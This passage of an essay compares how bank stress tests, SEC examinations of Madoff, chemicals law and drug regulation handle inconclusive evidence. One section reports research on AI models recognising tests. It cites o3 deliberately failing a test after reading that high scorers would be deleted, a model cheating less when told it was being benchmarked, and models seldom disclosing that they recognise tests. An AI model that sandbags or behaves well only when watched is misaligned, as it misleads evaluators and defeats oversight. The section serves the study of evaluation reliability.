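The European Banking Authority (EBA), which had replaced the committee, ran the next test in 2011. The test assumed a recession that left economic output 4 percentage points below the forecast, according to the EBA's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011). It also used a stricter definition of capital than the year before, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Review* (2011). Agence Europe's *8 banks fail and 16 banks scrape through stress tests* (2011) reported that eight of 90 banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion, and another 16 only just passed. Some accounts give 91 banks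 because the German bank Helaba withdrew at the last moment. Credit Writedowns' *2011 EU wide stress test results*, a blog post, counts Helaba as a further failure.

The test scenario reduced the value of some government bonds but did not include a government default. Critics told the Australian broadcaster SBS that it should have, as many people thought a Greek default very likely. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank with large holdings of government debt, passed comfortably in July. By October it could no longer borrow enough to finance itself, and the Belgian, French and Luxembourg governments broke it up. The test measured capital, but Dexia's immediate problem was that other institutions had stopped lending to it.

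All the banks faced the same basic scenario, so the 82 passes were not independent evidence that the banking system was safe. If that scenario left out the crisis that followed, it did so for every bank. In December 2011, the EBA valued banks' government bonds at market prices, raised the required capital ratio from 5 to 9 per cent, and found a shortfall of about €115 billion. Much of the increase in the shortfall came from the higher requirement, so it does not measure how wrong the July test was. How many banks pass or fail depends heavily on choices that supervisors make before the test.

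However, the prospect of publicly failing the 2011 test made banks raise capital before the results came out. Twenty banks would have failed based on their capital at the end of 2010, with a shortfall of €26.8 billion, but the EBA allowed banks to count any capital they raised by the end of April. The EBA's chair noted a cluster of board meetings just before that deadline, and the banks in the sample increased their capital by about €50 billion in four months. This was part of the reason few banks failed in July.

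### The American test of 2009

The American stress test of 2009 is the main example of a test that calmed a crisis. In February, the Treasury Secretary announced a test of the 19 largest banking companies. The results, published in May, were largely adverse, since ten companies needed more capital, about $75 billion in total. Confidence in the banks nevertheless improved.

One explanation is that the test was rigorous and gave investors information they lacked. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2014), cited by Frame and colleagues, studied share prices around the announcements and found that investors had already largely worked out which banks were short of capital, but not by how much. Shares in banks with larger gaps than expected did worse. This suggests that the test produced new information and that investors believed it.

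The other explanation is that a bank unable to raise the missing capital privately could get it from the Treasury. Frame and colleagues call this support critical to the test's credibility. With it, a bad result no longer meant that a bank would collapse.

The two explanations are compatible. Supervisors who have no money to offer may hesitate to announce a large shortfall because the announcement could start a panic, and a backstop makes disclosure safer. In 2010 and 2011, by contrast, European supervisors had no common fund for recapitalising banks, and each government had to rescue its own. No one can separate the effects of rigour and money using a single crisis, but the American case suggests that adverse findings are easier to publish when someone has already arranged the response.

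Stress tests have since become routine. In June 2025, all 22 banks in the Federal Reserve's test stayed above their minimum requirements in a scenario where house prices fell by 33 per cent, three times the fall in OFHEO's test. The EBA, which tested 64 banks that summer, has set no pass mark since 2016. Supervisors use the results when they decide how much capital each bank should hold. The lack of a pass mark makes it harder for a bank to present its result as proof that it is safe.

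Disclosure is again in dispute. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its models and scenarios for public comment, which banks had long demanded. Governor Michael Barr opposed the plan, warning that it would weaken the test. OFHEO's experience supports his concern, since full disclosure made its test hard to change and allowed the companies it regulated to take risks that the model did not capture. But secrecy prevents outsiders from finding errors in the models. In February 2026, the Federal Reserve decided to leave the capital requirements that depend on the test unchanged until 2027 so that it could first consider the comments.

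The European Central Bank instead used a reverse stress test for its 2026 exercise. It asked 110 banks to identify geopolitical events that would lower their capital ratios by at least 3 percentage points. Because each bank looks for its own weaknesses, the banks are less likely to all miss the same risk, although each may be tempted to overlook an embarrassing weakness.

### The examinations of Bernard Madoff's firm

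Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, confessed in December 2008 to running the largest known Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises American investment firms, had received six substantial complaints about him since 1992. The SEC's Inspector General told the Senate that the agency had responded with three examinations and two investigations, none of which uncovered the fraud (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*).

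Experts who advised the Inspector General considered it essential in any suspected Ponzi scheme to confirm with an independent third party that the trades took place. The SEC never completed this check. In 1992, its staff wanted records from the central depository for American securities but got them from Madoff instead. In 2004, examiners drafted a letter asking an industry regulator for trading data but did not send it because they thought the data would take too long to review. The experts said this data would have been enough to reveal the scheme.

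Separate SEC offices conducted two nearly identical examinations of Madoff's firm in 2004 and 2005. Neither office knew about the other's examination until Madoff told one team that the other had already asked for the same information. Both examinations focused on front-running, or trading ahead of a customer's large order to profit from the price change it will cause. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) explains that front-running seemed a plausible reason for his steady profits. But front-running requires real trades, and Madoff's were fictitious, so a second examination of this kind could add almost nothing to the first about whether he was trading at all.

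This common-mode failure was only part of the problem, because some of the enquiries did produce adverse evidence. A financial institution that Madoff said cleared his trades replied that it had no record of any activity in the period in question. The official who received the reply did not pursue it, and the examiners on the case testified that they never saw it. In a later investigation, an industry regulator reported that Madoff had held no options on a date when he should have had some, and again the staff did not follow up. An investigation can therefore end with a reassuring result even when one of its own checks has found evidence of the danger.

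Kotz found no evidence that improper connections with Madoff had influenced the staff, or that senior officials had interfered. The SEC Office of Inspector General blamed inexperienced teams, poor planning and the lack of a formal procedure for handling complaints. The head of the examinations office pointed to the small number of examiners for the many firms they oversaw.

The effect on investors is clearer here than in the banking cases. Kotz reported that the SEC's failure to find fraud had reassured people who were unsure about investing, and that Madoff mentioned the examinations to anyone who hesitated. Investors took the results to mean there was no fraud, though the examiners had never properly investigated that question. Several private firms, which had no legal power to demand information, looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest.

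### AI models that recognise tests

Madoff knew when examiners were in his office and could prepare for them. Many AI models can now also tell a test from ordinary use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This could cause a common-mode failure, in which otherwise different tests all miss the same bad behaviour because the model recognises each one and behaves better.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and tasks and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each family of closed models, the newest scored highest. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported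 that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being evaluated to nearly the American level within a few months.

Researchers cannot rely on models to disclose that they have recognised a test. According to AI Security Institute figures cited in O’Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests correctly 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent.

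Whether a model recognises a test matters for safety only if this changes its behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. The clearest examples come from artificial situations. O'Brien describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 found a note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then deliberately failed the test. Such deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, would make a test of dangerous capabilities falsely reassuring.

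*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small experiment in November 2026 that gave a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line explaining that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57 and 53 per cent. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison rests on one task. If the effect is general, an evaluator whose tests were all labelled this plainly would see only about a fifth of the cheating, and running more such tests would not correct the underestimate.

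Other studies found smaller effects or effects in the opposite direction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing a model's explicit remarks about being tested had at most small effects on its answers. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose substantially improved its results if the stated purpose was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong.

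Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so an evaluator who knows only that a model recognised a test cannot tell which way to correct the result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), also on LessWrong, makes this complaint about the published safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit records, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. According to cheema, the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness had changed the model's behaviour.

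An evaluator can also decline to give a result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator refused to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. The developer got no answer, but nobody could cite the tests as clearance the way Madoff cited his examinations.

Developers are also looking for tests without this weakness. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes details that identify the users, and tests how a new model handles them. These conversations contain fewer of the artificial cues that reveal a test. However, they reflect what people asked of the earlier model, so they may include few tasks that only the new one can do.

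## Who must prove what: the burden of proof in chemicals law

When an evaluator declines to give a result, as one did with a frontier AI model, rules that lawmakers wrote before any testing usually determine whether the product is on sale in the meantime. American and European chemicals laws set these rules very differently.

### How the rules turn one study into opposite decisions

Besides deciding who bears the burden of proof and what happens by default, lawmakers set a standard of proof, which is what the side with the burden must show and how convincingly. People often use "burden of proof" for all three, but lawmakers can change each one separately.

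Suppose researchers follow a group of factory workers who handle a solvent. At the ordinary death rate, four would have died of leukaemia, but seven did. That is 1.75 times the expected number, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.70 to 3.61. The P value is 0.11, so the result is not statistically significant. It is also inconclusive, because the interval includes both no effect and a tripling of the death rate.

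The study still contains some information. Seven deaths are about 2.3 times as probable if the solvent doubles the death rate as if it has no effect. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should now put the probability of a doubling at 70 per cent.

| What the law requires | Does the study satisfy it? | What happens to the solvent |
|---|---|---|
| The agency must show that a doubling is more likely than no effect | Yes | The agency can restrict it |
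| The agency must show a statistically significant increase | No | It stays on sale |
| The company must show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the solvent does not double the death rate | No | It stays off the market |
| The company must show the same, but may sell the solvent until the authority rules | No | It stays on sale for now |

Lawmakers who want to protect workers can therefore move the burden of proof to the company, or leave it with the agency and lower the standard of proof. If they move the burden but let sales continue in the meantime, the company has little reason to produce the evidence quickly.

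### Testing under the Toxic Substances Control Act

In 1976, Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collect information about industrial chemicals and restrict those that posed an "unreasonable risk". When the EPA began its reviews in 1979, about 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce. Companies could keep selling them unless the EPA acted.

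According to *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson 2009), testimony from Congress's audit office (GAO), the EPA could require a company to test one of these chemicals only after finding that the existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made large amounts of it and people or the environment might have substantial exposure. Then it had to write a regulation, which took between two and ten years. By 2009, the EPA had required tests for about 200 chemicals, or roughly one in 400 of those on its list.

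To obtain evidence of risk, the EPA needed either to have some already or to rely on production and exposure instead. Critics call this circular, which is slightly too strong given the second option. But the EPA often lacked exposure data as well, and collecting those could require a separate regulation.

The act also gave companies little reason to find out more. They had to report any data suggesting a substantial risk, but a company that ran no tests had nothing to report. Makers of new chemicals had to notify the EPA 90 days before starting production, and 85 per cent of these notices contained no health or safety test data. The EPA estimated the danger of a new chemical by comparing it with others of similar structure. Some of the inaction was the agency's choice. It could have restricted a new chemical because the information was insufficient, but Stephenson reported that it did not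 often use its authority to obtain more.

Even when a chemical was tested, the EPA did not always reach a decision. GAO's 1991 review *Toxic Substances* found that the agency had received test results for only 22 chemicals since 1976 and had assessed 13 of them. The EPA concluded that three were dangerous but did not restrict them, because it believed that the risks were not significant or unreasonable. That judgement could have been sound, since a toxic chemical may reach very few people, but it was hard to check because the agency had no established criteria for such decisions.

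### Benzene and "significant risk"

The Supreme Court took up the standard of proof in 1980, in a case about benzene, an ingredient of gasoline and many solvents. Since 1971, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had limited benzene in workplace air to an average of 10 parts per million (ppm). In 1974, its research arm noted a possible link between benzene and leukaemia but recommended no change, because all known cases involved very high exposure. In 1976, it considered the link conclusive and recommended a limit of 1 ppm, although it still lacked data on how the risk varied with the dose.

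OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit in 1978. Its general policy on carcinogens was to assume that no level was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could feasibly achieve. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that, under this policy, it did not matter whether there was any evidence of a leukaemia risk at 10 ppm. OSHA also believed that nobody could demonstrate absolute safety, so industry could not meet the burden of proof that OSHA had placed on it.

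The justices struck down the limit by five votes to four, but no opinion had a majority. Four of them agreed that a safe workplace need not be free of risk, and that OSHA must find a significant risk before it sets a permanent standard. Three of the four added that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure at 10 ppm posed such a risk. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapour significant.

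This standard was not especially strict. Stevens wrote that OSHA did not need scientific certainty and did not have to wait for deaths. But OSHA had difficulty meeting the standard because the data came mostly from workers with high exposure. *Assessing Regulatory Costs and Benefits*, a commentary on the lower court's ruling in the same case, notes that OSHA had said that even a rough estimate of the danger at low levels was impossible.

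OSHA later produced an estimate, and in 1987 it set the same limit of 1 ppm. The ruling forced the agency to do a better analysis, but for the nine years between its first attempt and the 1987 limit, employers could legally expose workers to ten times as much benzene.

For some other hazards, regulators did not get better evidence. In 1985, the Secretary of Labor, who oversees OSHA, considered the dust in cottonseed oil mills. According to a Justice Department brief, all the medical experts agreed that this dust had some biological activity similar to that of cotton textile mill dust, and they recommended medical monitoring of workers, partly to find out how large the risk was. The Secretary applied the Supreme Court's test and found "not sufficient evidence of significant risk" to justify lowering the exposure limits. Under OSHA's old policy for cancer-causing substances, the same uncertainty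 would have counted in favour of a lower limit.

### The asbestos ban of 1989

The EPA lost its asbestos case even though the evidence of harm was strong. It began work on a rule in 1979 and appointed a panel that reviewed more than 100 studies. The agency concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure, and in 1989 it issued a rule that would ban almost all asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the rule would save 202 lives, or 148 if it gave less weight to lives saved later, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

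Manufacturers challenged the rule in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The act required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection. Judge Smith (1991), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, accepted that asbestos was toxic and that the EPA had been right to use the act against it. But the EPA had compared only two situations, no further regulation and a ban, and its five versions of the ban differed only in their dates. According to Smith, the agency should have started with the mildest option and moved to stricter ones, calculating the costs and benefits of each, and should have banned asbestos only if no milder option gave adequate protection.

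Some of the court's criticisms were reasonable. On the EPA's figures, the rule as a whole cost roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved, but the ban on asbestos pipe cost $43 million to $76 million. The agency had also declined to assess the dangers of likely substitutes, some of which were known to cause cancer. It had counted lives saved only up to the year 2000, although asbestos diseases take decades to develop. A longer period would have increased the estimated benefits, so a better analysis might have made the ban easier to defend.

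Even so, the standard was hard to meet. The EPA had to prove both that asbestos was dangerous and that every milder measure would be inadequate, which meant predicting how well warning labels and workplace controls would perform. EPA officials told Stephenson's office that the cost of a restriction is usually easier to document than the risk. Uncertainty about the alternatives therefore made a ban harder to justify, even though there was little doubt that asbestos caused cancer.

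The court returned most of the rule to the EPA. The agency was free to redo the analysis, but it did not issue a new ban. Rothschild (2024), in a history of the episode, writes that people long considered the act a dead letter after this defeat. In the almost 33 years to 2009, the EPA used the act to restrict only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals, and it completed no new restriction after the ruling. This inaction followed an adverse finding and a defeat in court, so an inconclusive test cannot explain it.

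### Dioxin and formaldehyde

Some delays occurred before the EPA had finished assessing the danger. Dioxins are toxic by-products of burning waste and of some industrial processes. The EPA published an assessment of the most toxic one in 1985 and began a reassessment in 1991. It released drafts in 1994, 2000 and 2003, and the National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a review of the 2003 draft in 2006. In February 2012, 21 years after the reassessment began, the EPA completed the part on harms other than cancer and left the part on cancer for later.

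Formaldehyde, which manufacturers use in glues for wood panels, took longer to assess. The EPA began a new assessment in 1997 and released a draft in 2010. The National Academies criticised the draft's methods the following year. The EPA released a second draft in 2022 and the final version in August 2024, 27 years after starting.

These dates do not measure how long people went without protection, because the government could act under other laws. By the EPA's estimate, known American releases of dioxins fell by about 90 per cent between 1987 and 2000, largely because of limits on incinerators. California restricted formaldehyde in wood panels, and Congress followed in 2010. In 2009, Stephenson had reported that some groups wanted the EPA to seek new legislation on formaldehyde because of the legal hurdles under the 1976 act.

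Part of the delay was useful, since the reviewers of the 2010 formaldehyde draft found real faults in it. The 11 years between that review and the next draft are much harder to justify. The law set no deadline for these assessments, so each further round of review postponed a conclusion without anyone having to decide that the delay was worthwhile.

### The 2016 reform and the rulings of 2026

Congress rewrote the act in 2016, removing the "least burdensome" requirement and telling the EPA to disregard cost when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. It also set deadlines for evaluations and required the EPA to restrict any chemical it found to pose an unreasonable risk. A company can no longer begin making a new chemical just because the review period has run out. ELR's *Toxic Substances Control Act*, an outline of the amended law, lists direct orders among the ways the EPA can require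 tests. The EPA must still show, with substantial evidence, that an existing chemical poses an unreasonable risk.

In March 2024, the EPA used its new powers to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the one type of asbestos that American industry still imported. The rule covers certain gaskets and brake parts and the filters that some plants use to make chlorine, according to a lawyer's commentary, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026). Companies have between several months and several years to stop using them. In 2025, the EPA asked the court handling challenges to the rule to wait while it considered changes. The changes could have taken two and a half years, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025). The agency dropped the plan that July.

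The challenges ended up in the Fifth Circuit, which had overturned the 1989 ban. Industry associations argued that the new ban went too far, while a steelworkers' union, public health groups and firefighters wanted it to go further. On 19 November 2026, Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, dismissed all the challenges because none of these groups had properly shown that the rule injured it or its members. The firefighters had cited figures suggesting that they develop mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, at twice the normal rate. Gelman reports that the court called their claim of increased risk vague conjecture.

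In this case the challengers bore the burden of proof, and the rule would stand unless they met it. The ban therefore stands in full, although the judges never considered whether the evidence supports it.

Two months earlier, a different panel of the same court had examined the evidence for a similar rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint removers and degreasers, and struck the rule down. The EPA had evaluated 53 uses of the solvent in 2020 and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). It later made a single finding for the whole chemical and, in 2024, banned 40 of the uses. For the other 13, it set an eight-hour exposure limit of 2 ppm, compared with OSHA's 25 ppm.

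According to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026), the court held that the EPA had to establish the risk for each use separately. It also found no substantial evidence for the agency's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. Although the court did not find that methylene chloride was safe, the stricter limits and the bans ceased to apply, and the EPA must start again if it wants to replace them.

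The court's point about protective equipment shows that a risk estimate can depend heavily on an unverified assumption. The EPA may miss a serious danger to workers without respirators if it assumes that everyone wears one, but it overstates the danger in well-run factories if it assumes that nobody does. A survey of actual practice could narrow the uncertainty, but until someone conducts one, the side with the burden of proof loses.

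Courts can also demand evidence for a decision not to regulate. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*, a law firm's summary from 2026, reports that another appeals court sent back the EPA's rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because the agency lacked substantial evidence for its decision not to regulate some of the ways people come into contact with the chemical. Courts can review a reasoned refusal in this way, but such review is less useful when an agency has made no decision, unless the law sets a deadline. The reformed act does set deadlines, and the same summary lists 14 chemicals for which the EPA still has to propose rules.

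The EPA may also narrow its evaluations. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) describes a proposal to let the agency leave out particular uses, along with exposures that it considers unlikely to cause unreasonable risk. This would save effort on trivial risks, but the agency would be deciding that some risks were trivial before evaluating them.

### REACH and the limits of moving the burden

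REACH, the European Union's law on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, took a different approach when it came into force in June 2007. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must first register it and supply data on its hazards. Companies already selling a substance had until 2010, 2013 or 2018 to register it, depending mainly on the quantity.

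The rules are stricter for substances on a list of the most hazardous, which companies may use only with an authorisation. Stephenson explains that an applicant must generally show that it can adequately control the risk or, failing that, that the benefits of the use outweigh the risk and there is no suitable alternative. For these substances, the law shifts the burden of proof to the company and, on paper, makes prohibition the default. REACH also draws on the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty is not a sufficient reason to postpone protection against serious harm.

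The new burden produced a lot of information. By the last deadline in 2018, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances, whereas the EPA had managed to require tests for about 200 in three decades. The figures are not directly comparable, because many European registrations relied on older studies or on data from similar substances. But European regulators at least had a file on each substance, which American regulators often did not.

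Registration is not approval, and a company can start selling a substance before anyone has examined its data closely. The law originally required the European Chemicals Agency to check at least 5 per cent of the registration files in each quantity band. In 2018, German government scientists reported that about a third of the files they had examined on the highest-volume chemicals did not meet the data requirements. The EU raised the minimum share to 20 per cent in 2020. When the agency finds a gap, it has to consult the company and the national governments before it can demand a new study, and the study may take years. Sales generally continue in the meantime.

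Authorisation has been slow too. Chromium trioxide, which companies use to plate metal, causes lung cancer. The EU banned its use without an authorisation after September 2017, but allowed companies that had applied in time to continue until they received an answer. A group of suppliers had applied in 2015 on behalf of many users. The European Commission granted most of their request in December 2020, more than three years after the 2017 deadline. In April 2023, the EU's Court of Justice annulled much of that authorisation because the Commission had lacked enough information to establish that the applicants met the conditions. The court let the authorisation remain in effect for up to another year to avoid an abrupt stop.

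The companies had the burden of proof throughout, and their evidence was incomplete. They could still use the substance during the review because that was the default, as in the last row of the table above. An immediate halt would also have disrupted manufacturers of aircraft parts and other products that depended on the plating. REACH largely solved the problem of missing files, but it left regulators with too few staff and too little time to evaluate them.

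For an ordinary restriction, the burden of proof remains with the authorities. To ban a substance that is not subject to authorisation, European regulators must show that it poses an unacceptable risk, much as the EPA must.

### The dispute over AI evaluations

In most countries, a company may release a new AI model unless a specific law prevents it, so the default is similar to the one for existing chemicals in 1976. Some AI safety campaigners argue that outside evaluations reinforce this arrangement. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities, and if they find none, people treat the model as safe. The campaigners say that, in effect, the public has to prove that a model is dangerous. They would prefer developers to have to prove that it is safe by submitting evidence to a government body before release, as drug companies do for new medicines.

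The Active Site trial neither showed nor excluded a doubling of novices' completion rate, so it would matter a great deal who bore the burden of proof. An authority that had to prove a doubling before restricting the models would have failed, and so would a developer that had to rule one out before release.

Defenders of evaluations reply that laws on frontier AI now exist, including the EU's AI Act and state laws in California and New York, and that evaluators helped bring them about. Lawmakers are reluctant to require tests that nobody knows how to perform, so evaluators who develop the methods make legislation easier. The defenders add that anyone who wants a new law has to persuade lawmakers in any case. The United States did not require drug companies to prove that their products work until 1962, after a disaster and decades of weaker laws.

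This last reply is correct about politics but does not fully answer the objection. Campaigners can accept that they must persuade a legislature to act and still ask it to pass a law that places the burden of proof on developers, as the EU did with chemicals.

Evaluators took no legal duty away from developers, because developers had none, so the claim that evaluators moved the burden is also too strong as a description of the law. They may have changed expectations, if officials came to regard a clear test result as sufficient. The British AI Security Institute has tried to prevent this by stating that it does not designate any system as safe. Neither side offers much evidence about whether lawmakers would have passed stricter laws, or none, without evaluators.

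A more practical disagreement is about the standard of proof. Some of the campaigners want developers to show beyond reasonable doubt that a model is safe. Opponents answer that no one knows how to do this, so the requirement would amount to a ban on new models. OSHA's benzene policy similarly required industry to prove absolute safety, which the agency itself thought impossible. People who believe that AI might cause human extinction may think a ban is justified, but then they should argue for it openly. Developers could meet a lower standard, such as showing that a model does not raise a particular risk by more than an agreed amount.

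Other objections concern the harm done by wrongful restrictions. Some people sympathetic to the proposal warn against copying the American system of drug approval, which they think has kept useful medicines from patients, and suggest aviation as a better model. Others fear that strict rules would slow the most careful developers and let less careful ones overtake them. How serious this problem is depends on whether the rules would also apply to those competitors.

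A developer that bears the burden of proof could still meet it with poor evidence. If the law accepted a fixed set of behavioural tests, a model could detect the tests and behave well during them, and its developer would have satisfied the law. Some proponents would therefore let developers rely on other evidence, such as how they trained the model or what researchers can learn from its internal workings. Regulators would then need the expertise to judge each case on its merits, and Europe's experience with chemical files suggests this could take a long time.

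## Warning signs that accumulate slowly: drug safety after approval

Some AI safety campaigners want to copy the drug approval system, in which an unclear result keeps a new medicine off the market. This makes it hard to argue that weak evidence at this stage leaves people exposed to danger. After approval, however, the drug stays on sale unless someone produces a good reason to remove it, and regulators can again put off a decision while they wait for better evidence.

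American law took this form after two disasters. In 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid antibiotic that it had made with a poisonous solvent and never tested for safety, and more than 100 people died. The next year, Congress required companies to submit safety evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling it.

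In 1960, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey received an application for thalidomide, a sedative popular in Europe. She considered the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60-day period after which the drug would have been approved automatically. In late 1961, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States. Kelsey had worried mainly about nerve damage, so her delay protected people from a harm that nobody had yet shown. In 1962, Congress abolished automatic approval and required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

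Trials before approval can miss many harms. If 5,000 people take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.06 per cent on its rate. That is reassuring about a distinctive harm such as liver failure, but a moderate increase in a common illness is harder to detect. Doctors can report suspected side effects, but a doctor whose 75-year-old patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that over 90 per cent of serious drug reactions go unreported.

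### How inconclusive trials add up

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials into one estimate. In a cumulative meta-analysis, researchers repeat the calculation each time a new trial reports, which shows when the combined evidence first became convincing. The simplest version works as follows:

1. For each trial, take the logarithm of the risk ratio and calculate its standard error, *s*. For rare events, *s* is about √(1/*a* + 1/*b*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of events in two groups of equal size.
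2. Give each trial a weight of 1/*s*², so that more precise trials count for more.
3. Take the weighted average of the logarithms and convert it back into a risk ratio.
4. The standard error of the average is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight. It shrinks as trials accumulate, and so does the confidence interval.

Suppose a company runs five trials, each with 2,000 people on a drug and 2,000 in a comparison group. In each trial, 15 people on the drug and 10 in the comparison group have a heart attack. Real results would vary more, but identical ones make the effect of pooling easy to see.

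| Trials pooled | Heart attacks (drug / comparison) | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 / 10 | 1.5 | 0.67–3.34 | 0.321 |
| 2 | 30 / 20 | 1.5 | 0.85–2.64 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 45 / 30 | 1.5 | 0.95–2.38 | 0.085 |
| 4 | 60 / 40 | 1.5 | 1.01–2.24 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 75 / 50 | 1.5 | 1.05–2.15 | 0.026 |

The evidence of danger grows with every trial, because all five point toward an increase in risk, even though each has too little statistical power to detect it alone. A regulator who read the trials one at a time would see five null results and might become more confident with each that the drug is safe.

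Testing the pooled results for significance after every trial increases the chance of a false alarm. If the drug is harmless and the trials are equally large, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14 per cent after five tests and 19 per cent after ten. Researchers can compensate by requiring stronger evidence at each test. Pooling reduces only errors due to chance, so if every trial excluded people with heart disease, researchers would learn little about those patients from the combined result.

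### Vioxx and the naproxen explanation

In May 1999, the FDA approved Vioxx, Merck's brand of the painkiller rofecoxib. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two related enzymes, one of which helps protect the stomach. Vioxx mainly blocks the other, so Merck hoped it would cause fewer ulcers.

Studies before approval had already given a theoretical reason to worry about the heart, because they found that Vioxx reduced the body's production of a substance that widens blood vessels and hinders clotting. Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), a later briefing for the agency's advisers, reports that the approval trials had shown no sign of a problem. Compared with people on older painkillers, those on Vioxx had 0.92 times the risk of serious clotting events such as heart attacks and strokes. However, the confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 1.67, so the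 trials could not rule out an increase of two-thirds.

The first strong warning came in March 2000 from VIGOR, a trial of 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took Vioxx, at twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use, and half took naproxen. The Vioxx group had less than half the rate of serious stomach and gut complications, 0.59 per 100 patients per year compared with 1.37 on naproxen. But 45 people on Vioxx had a serious clotting event, compared with 19 on naproxen, a risk ratio of 2.38 (confidence interval 1.39 to 4.00).

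Most of the difference came from heart attacks, with 20 on Vioxx and four on naproxen. The published article reported 17 for Vioxx. According to the Canadian medical journal CMAJ, at least two of the article's authors had known about the three missing heart attacks months before publication. Merck replied that the three had occurred after the trial's cut-off date. The FDA had the higher count in its files, so the omission misled doctors more than the regulator.

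VIGOR had no placebo group because arthritis patients without pain relief would have suffered and left the study, an FDA official told the Senate (Kweder, 2004). Without that comparison, the result could mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. Merck preferred the second explanation and had some evidence for it. Two trials were comparing a lower dose of Vioxx with a placebo in elderly people with early Alzheimer's disease, and Merck found no excess of clotting events on Vioxx in their interim results.

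If Vioxx was harmless, naproxen must have prevented about 16 of 20 heart attacks, or 80 per cent, far more than aspirin does. For all serious clotting events, the required reduction was 58 per cent, or 28 per cent at the lower end of the confidence interval. Naproxen could plausibly have explained part of the difference between the two drugs, but it was hard to believe that it explained all of it.

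A patient choosing between these two drugs did not need to know which explanation was right. With about 4,000 people in each group, those on Vioxx had about 21 fewer serious stomach and gut complications and 26 more serious clotting events. The cause mattered for patients considering a different painkiller, a lower dose of Vioxx, or taking aspirin with Vioxx, which VIGOR did not allow.

The FDA received the results in June 2000 and discussed them with its advisers in February 2001. It changed the label in April 2002, 22 months after receiving them. The new label described the extra heart attacks, along with the reassuring Alzheimer's data, and advised against long-term use of the high dose. The change took so long partly because the FDA had to negotiate the wording with Merck and could not order a new safety trial of a drug already on sale. Congress gave it stronger powers over labels and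 safety trials in 2007.

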